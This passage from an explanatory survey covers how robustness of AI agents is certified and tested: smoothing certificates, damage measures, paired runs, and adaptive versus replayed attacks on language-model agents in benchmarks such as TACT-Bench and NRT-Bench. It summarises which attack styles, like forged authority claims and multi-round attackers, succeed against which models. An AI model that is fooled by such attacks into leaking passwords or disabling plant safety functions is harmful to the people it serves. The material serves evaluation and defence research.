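These limits are small for images. Changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 produces a change of length 0.33. With σ = 0.33, which is a lot of noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, B = σ covers only one such frame. Attacking all of the roughly 100 frames in a round this way takes ten times that length, and the bound is then practically zero (own calculation). The certificate is therefore more useful against a few well-timed changes than against attacks on every frame, like those RADIAL withstood in tests.

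In experiments, the certified returns for one-point Pong and CartPole were higher than what undefended agents earned under an actual attack. The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The bound allows for one early disturbance ruining every later point, but each point in Pong starts almost afresh. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, they did much less harm than the bound allows, but they can't tell whether the bound is too loose or their attack too weak.

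### Certified actions and searched trajectories

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions as well as the return. For actions, the agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no change shorter than

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

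can alter the choice. With averages of 0.8 and 0.6, r is about 0.29σ. Because the agent averages over the noise, its action reveals almost nothing about any single noisy copy, so this guarantee does hold step by step against an attacker that reacts. In practice it depends on sampled averages and on an estimate of the lowest and highest possible Q-values.

To extend its guarantee from actions to the return, CROP follows every action that an attack of a given size might cause, then every action that might follow it, and so on. The certificate is the lowest return among these trajectories. The search requires an environment without randomness, and it grows quickly. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million trajectories.

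CROP's other certificate for the return adds noise to every observation, as policy smoothing does, and bounds a percentile of the return. If an attacker can change each of 100 observations by 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack (own calculation). The proof treats the episode's disturbances as one long input chosen in advance, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same bound for an attacker that reacts during the episode.

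Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods. RADIAL had the best certificates on Freeway, and the 2020 penalty had the best on Pong. On Pong, the trajectory search gave non-zero guarantees only for very small attacks. Some methods that earned the same return under attack had very different certificates. The share of certified actions also does not reliably predict the return. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on Pong, the penalised agent had all its actions certified at 1/255, compared with only 89% for RADIAL, yet RADIAL performed much better under attack at 5/255.

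### What the guarantees leave out

Both certificates assume that the attacker adds numbers to an observation and that the length of the change is a sensible measure of its size, but neither assumption holds for a forged headline.

Some delays formally count as changes of limited size. For example, a thermometer reading that is ten minutes old differs from the current temperature by at most half a degree. Over a day's 1,440 readings, however, those changes can have a Euclidean norm of 19 degrees, and the controller would need random noise of about that size for a useful bound (own calculation). The bound doesn't cover a delayed command to the boiler, because the observation is correct.

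The guarantees also don't cover the actions of other participants. The blocker that lay on the ground changed the true state, and the runner observed that state accurately. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that words such as "robustness" and "certified defence" can mislead non-experts, because their method doesn't address changes in the environment.

CROP's guarantees apply to a policy that has finished learning. Policy smoothing is more general because its proof allows the agent to change during the episode. In principle, it could cover a controller that retunes itself every night, if the controller's whole period of operation were treated as one episode. But testers estimate p by repeating the episode, 10,000 times in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, and here the controller would have to redo all its learning in each repetition. The bound also wouldn't cover an attacker who alters the rewards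 or the stored log instead of the noisy observations.

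## How is the damage measured, and can a recorded attack be reused?

A certificate bounds one stated quantity, such as the probability of reaching a target return. Most agents have no certificate, so testers attack them and measure the damage, and the conclusion can depend on the measure they choose. For an image classifier, the usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of altered pictures that it still labels correctly. An agent's errors compound over an episode, so the equivalent measure, the share of steps it gets right, can be misleading.

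*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without an attacker on sequences of about six office tasks, such as answering emails, and checked whether each step sent private information to the wrong person. Across six models, 68.1% to 89.5% of steps passed, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences passed at every step. If errors were independent, the lowest and highest step pass rates would mean that about 10% and 51% of six-step sequences passed (own calculation). In the paper's pilot study, 67 of 87 leaks occurred in steps where the agent did what the user had asked, so counting completed tasks would have missed them.

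### One episode, seven measures

Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and trades for eight days. Its owner wants the account to finish with at least $1,050 and never fall below $900. Without an attack, the agent buys a broad fund on day 1 and holds it. On day 3, an attacker plants a false report to make the agent move all its money into one company. The company's shares fall sharply and then recover.

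| Account at the end of day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | $1,010 | $1,020 | $1,030 | $1,040 | $1,050 | $1,060 | $1,070 | $1,080 |
| Attack on day 3 | $1,010 | $1,020 | $1,020 | $800 | $850 | $950 | $1,030 | $1,090 |

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost return | Return without the attack minus return under attack | −$10 (the agent did better under attack) |
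| Task failure | Whether the agent missed its goal | No |
| Attack success | Whether the attacker achieved its stated aim | Yes |
| Change from the clean run | Decisions that differ from the run without an attack | 1 of 8 |
| Largest drawdown | Largest fall from an earlier peak | 21.6%, compared with none |
| Time to failure | Time from the attack until the agent first breaks a limit | 1 day |
| Recovery | Time from the attack until the agent is back to normal | 4 or 5 days |

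A tester who reports only lost return or task failure would call this attack harmless, although the agent broke its owner's limit and a lucky rise in the share price saved it. *AutoRedTrader* had the same problem on real prices, where some attacks changed the agent's decisions and raised its return. Counting changed decisions also understates the effect here, because the agent decides to hold from day 4 onwards in both runs but owns different shares in each.

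The recovery time depends on what "normal" means. On day 7 the agent regains the value the account had before the attack, and on day 8 it reaches the value the account would have had without the attack. A tester has to choose one definition in advance.

Time to failure is defined only for episodes that fail, so its average can mislead. An agent that fails in half its episodes, after ten steps on average, would look more robust by this measure than one that fails in 1% of episodes after a single step. Reporting the share of episodes that have failed by each step avoids this.

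### Paired runs

Several of these measures need a run without the attack for comparison. Testers usually run the episode twice with the same random seed, a number that determines all of the simulator's random choices. Both runs then have the same weather or customers, and at the start they differ only in the attack.

Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the weather makes a heating controller's daily return vary with a standard deviation of 100, and the returns of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between two paired runs has a standard deviation of 45, compared with 141 for two unrelated runs, so the tester needs a tenth as many pairs for the same precision (own calculation).

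After the first changed action, however, the agent is in a different state, and the same seed may no longer produce the same random events. If the simulator takes its random numbers from a single list and the changed action causes one extra event, every later event gets a different number. Separate lists for the weather, the customers and the equipment prevent this, but they don't return the two runs to the same state. A large difference late in the episode may therefore come from a series of small chance events that any changed action could have triggered. To check, a tester can make a harmless change to one action, see how far the runs drift apart, and then repeat the whole comparison with many seeds.

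Language models add their own randomness, since a hosted model may answer the same input differently even with a fixed seed. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked two customer-service assistants with and without a reminder of the shop's rules. The average failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it. But about one conversation in ten ended differently, with 4.8% failing only without the reminder and 5.8% only with it. A tester who compared only a few pairs of conversations could easily have concluded that the reminder helped or that it did harm.

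### Attacks that learn from each reply

Testers would also like to fix the attacks in advance so that every agent faces the same test, but a recorded attack fits the trajectory of the agent it was aimed at and may not work on another. Suppose a false thermometer reading fooled one controller at 7:01, when the room was just above 20 degrees. If another controller has let the room cool to 19.8 degrees by then and already has the boiler on, the same reading changes nothing. In a conversation, the attacker's recorded third message may answer an objection that the new agent never raised.

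*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attack gains by responding to its target. In each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios, a defending model does a job such as reviewing expenses, and an attacking model controls part of what it reads. A contest lasts up to 15 rounds. In each round, the attacker writes a new text, the defender responds, and a program checks whether the response breaks the scenario's rule. The attacker remembers all earlier rounds, while the defender starts fresh each time. Three models played both roles, with five contests per scenario for each pairing of attacker and defender, or 945 in total.

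The table shows the percentage of contests that the attackers had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing, and the rates were still rising at round 15. More rounds also mean more attempts, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned. Jain and colleagues therefore gave attackers 15 attempts on three scenarios, with and without access to the earlier rounds. The attackers won 13 of 36 contests with access and none without it. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

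The attacker's success also depends on whether the defender remembers earlier rounds. In another test with three scenarios, the attacker won 57.4% of contests against defenders that started afresh and 31.5% against defenders with memory. It won only 14.8% when its instructions were adapted to a defender with memory. A defender that remembers failed attempts has more reason to distrust the next one, so rates measured against defenders without memory don't apply directly to an agent that keeps one long conversation. The main setup also ran no tools, so a success means a forbidden output, not an action with consequences.

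### Replaying successful attacks

Jain and colleagues then replayed the sequences of texts from 62 successful contests three times against each model, without letting the attacker change anything. The replays worked in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the model that the sequence had originally beaten, and in 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two models. The table shows the percentage for each combination.

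| Recorded against | Replayed on Opus | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.4 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8 | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 | 5.3 | 73.7 |

A third of the replays failed even against the same model. Every recording had met the same success criterion the first time, so random variation in the models' answers probably explains many of these failures.

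A recorded test can also favour some agents over others, depending on which agent the attacks were recorded against. A set recorded only against Gemini would make GPT-5.4 look nearly immune, while one recorded against GPT-5.4 would make the two look equally vulnerable. Of the 62 recordings, 38 came from contests against Gemini.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) bases its comparison on replay. It simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant, where five agents with different roles, all running on the same model, operate the plant together. An attacker sends them messages in sessions of up to ten turns, posing, for example, as a supplier or a member of management. The simulator tracks six safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

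Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions on GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The attacks succeeded in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. In 50 sessions the attack succeeded against at least one model, but no attack succeeded against all four. They conclude that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses.

Chance could produce the same pattern. If each model failed at random at its measured rate, independently of the others, about 55 sessions would succeed against at least one model and almost certainly none would succeed against all four (own calculation). Each session ran only once per model, so the results don't show whether a failure reflects a lasting weakness or chance. Repeating each session several times would help distinguish them.

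Lee and colleagues state that their replayed sessions are not a worst case. Some of the recordings came from attacks on a particular model and may suit its weaknesses. When the attacker wrote new messages for each model, the share of sessions in which attacks succeeded was higher than on replay, rising from 11.4% to 23.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 8.7% to 37.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku did much worse than GPT-5.4-mini against new attacks but slightly better on replay.

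These rates come from different sets of sessions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of replay alone. The replayed set is a filtered selection, with no sessions from the configuration in which the two models differed most. In that configuration, new attacks succeeded in 1.4% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 43.1% against Haiku. Its omission probably explains part of the change in ranking.

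### Reliable on any fixed stream

Streaming algorithms in theoretical computer science offer a close parallel. A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence of items once and answers questions about it, using far less memory than storing the items would take. Many of these algorithms make random choices, and the usual guarantee covers any stream fixed before those choices are made. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which the attacker chooses each item after seeing all the earlier answers, and wins if any answer is too inaccurate.

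One well-known algorithm, the AMS sketch, estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items. If a stream contains A three times and B four times, the correct answer is 9 + 16 = 25. The algorithm gives each item a random sign, plus or minus, and adds up the signs as the items arrive. If A and B have the same sign, the total is 7 or −7, and its square is 49. If their signs differ, the total is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. The average of 49 and 1 is 25, so the algorithm keeps many such totals, each with its own random signs, and averages their squares.

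An attacker can learn about the hidden signs from the algorithm's answers. Suppose the attacker sends A once and B once, so the correct answer is 2. Each total contributes 4 if the signs of A and B agree and 0 if they differ. If the algorithm answers 1.8, the signs agree in only 45% of the totals, and the estimate will stay 10% too low as long as the attacker sends A and B equally often (own calculation). An attacker can cause much larger errors by combining many items. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that an attacker can push the estimate more than 50% away from the correct answer with 99% probability. The number of items needed grows only in proportion to the number of totals.

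Replaying recorded streams would rarely expose this weakness, because the algorithm is very likely to be accurate on each of them. Even a stream recorded during a successful attack would probably not harm a copy with new random signs. A deterministic algorithm's answers, by contrast, are predictable, so any adaptive attack on it amounts to one fixed stream, and a guarantee for all fixed streams covers that attack. Similarly, if an agent always responds the same way, some recording would expose each of its weaknesses, though the tester would have to find it. There may be no such recording for an agent that samples its actions.

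The proof is about counting algorithms and doesn't show how often real agents have weaknesses of this kind. But the situation it describes, where later items depend on an algorithm's random choices, is common, and it is normal for agents. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) points out that this dependence can arise even when nobody is attacking the algorithm.

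Ben-Eliezer and colleagues repair such algorithms by running several copies with separate random choices and switching between them before the attacker learns enough about any one copy to exploit it. For counting distinct items, this multiplies the memory by a factor that depends only on the permitted error. For some other problems, later work proved that protection against an adaptive attacker requires far more memory.

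### An average over 17 families

In *TACT-Bench*, a language model plays a customer who tries to get something that a shop's rules forbid. It can't see the rules, and it changes its approach after each reply. The attacks belong to 17 families, each with nine versions that differ only in details such as names and order numbers. Six assistants failed 39.3% of the time on average, but the average for each family ranged from 0% to 92.6%. The table shows the failure rates for seven families, in per cent. The last column shows the rates when the customer first had the assistant complete an unrelated, legitimate task.

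| Family | Attack alone | After a legitimate task |
|---|---|---|
| Account recovery contact | 92.6 | 90.9 |
| Refund destination | 90.7 | 98.0 |
| Expired return window | 48.1 | 45.9 |
| Trade-in value of a device | 33.3 | 95.8 |
| Promotion credit after a purchase | 7.4 | 90.8 |
| Change of pickup person | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Final-sale item | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The overall average depends heavily on which families the designers include. Without the four worst, it would be about 26% (own calculation). More versions of the same attack add little evidence, because an assistant that falls for one will often fall for the others. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues treat the family as the unit of evidence, the 95% interval for a single assistant is about ±18 points, compared with ±7 or 8 when they treat every version as independent.

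A fixed test is also limited because an attack's success can depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, as the last column shows. The promotion attack looks almost harmless at the start of a conversation but nearly always works after a legitimate task, and the average success rate over all attack families rises to 56.3%. By contrast, the defenders in *Adaptive Adversaries* became harder to fool when they had a memory of failed attacks.

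This benchmark also counts two different outcomes as failure. In 17.3% of episodes, the assistant took a forbidden action or made an unauthorised change. In another 22.0%, it did neither but failed to complete the permitted alternative that the customer eventually asked for. For Claude Opus 4.8, forbidden actions account for only 6.0 percentage points of the 28.2% failure rate. Two defences cut forbidden actions and unauthorised changes to 8.4% and 6.6%, but neither reduced the other kind of failure.

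A single average can also hide opposite weaknesses in different models. In a larger follow-up by Jain and colleagues, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal another user's password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. Attackers who forged claims of authority won 26 of 60 contests against Gemini and none against Opus. Jain and colleagues also tested an added paragraph with instructions to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. It stopped all attacks in two forged-authority scenarios, where 23 of 90 had worked before, but password leaks stayed at 18 of 45.

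### When recorded attacks are worth using

Replaying a recorded attack takes fewer model calls than running a live one. By Jain and colleagues' counts, a live contest took about 28 calls and a replay about 7 (own calculation). Replay also makes results easier to compare, because if two agents face the same messages, a difference between them can't come from the attacker writing better messages for one of them. Nor does replay need a model that will play the attacker. *TACT-Bench* left eight attacks out of its main results because the attacking model refused the role, but all eight succeeded when another model played the attacker.

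A live attack's success depends on the attacker's skill, so it doesn't show the worst case either. When attacking GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 won 15.2% of contests, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each won 6.7%. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful texts as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many contests.

Replaying a recorded attack is a good way to check whether a repair has fixed a known problem. A successful replay proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this attack failed this time. The repair may not stop new attacks, as KataGo's developers found when new attackers beat the repaired program. SentryBench has the same limit because its attack texts are fixed.

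To compare agents, testers can record the same number of attacks against each one and report separately how well each agent resists attacks recorded against the others. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks recorded against other agents succeeded in 2.7% of trials against Opus, 7.3% against GPT-5.4 and 40.3% against Gemini. Testers can also record the attacker's rule instead of its messages or readings. For example, the rule "report a value just below 20 whenever the room is just above it" works no matter when the new controller reaches that point.

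Lee and colleagues have not released the program that writes their attacks, so other testers can replay the recorded sessions but can't use the program to generate new attacks against newer agents.
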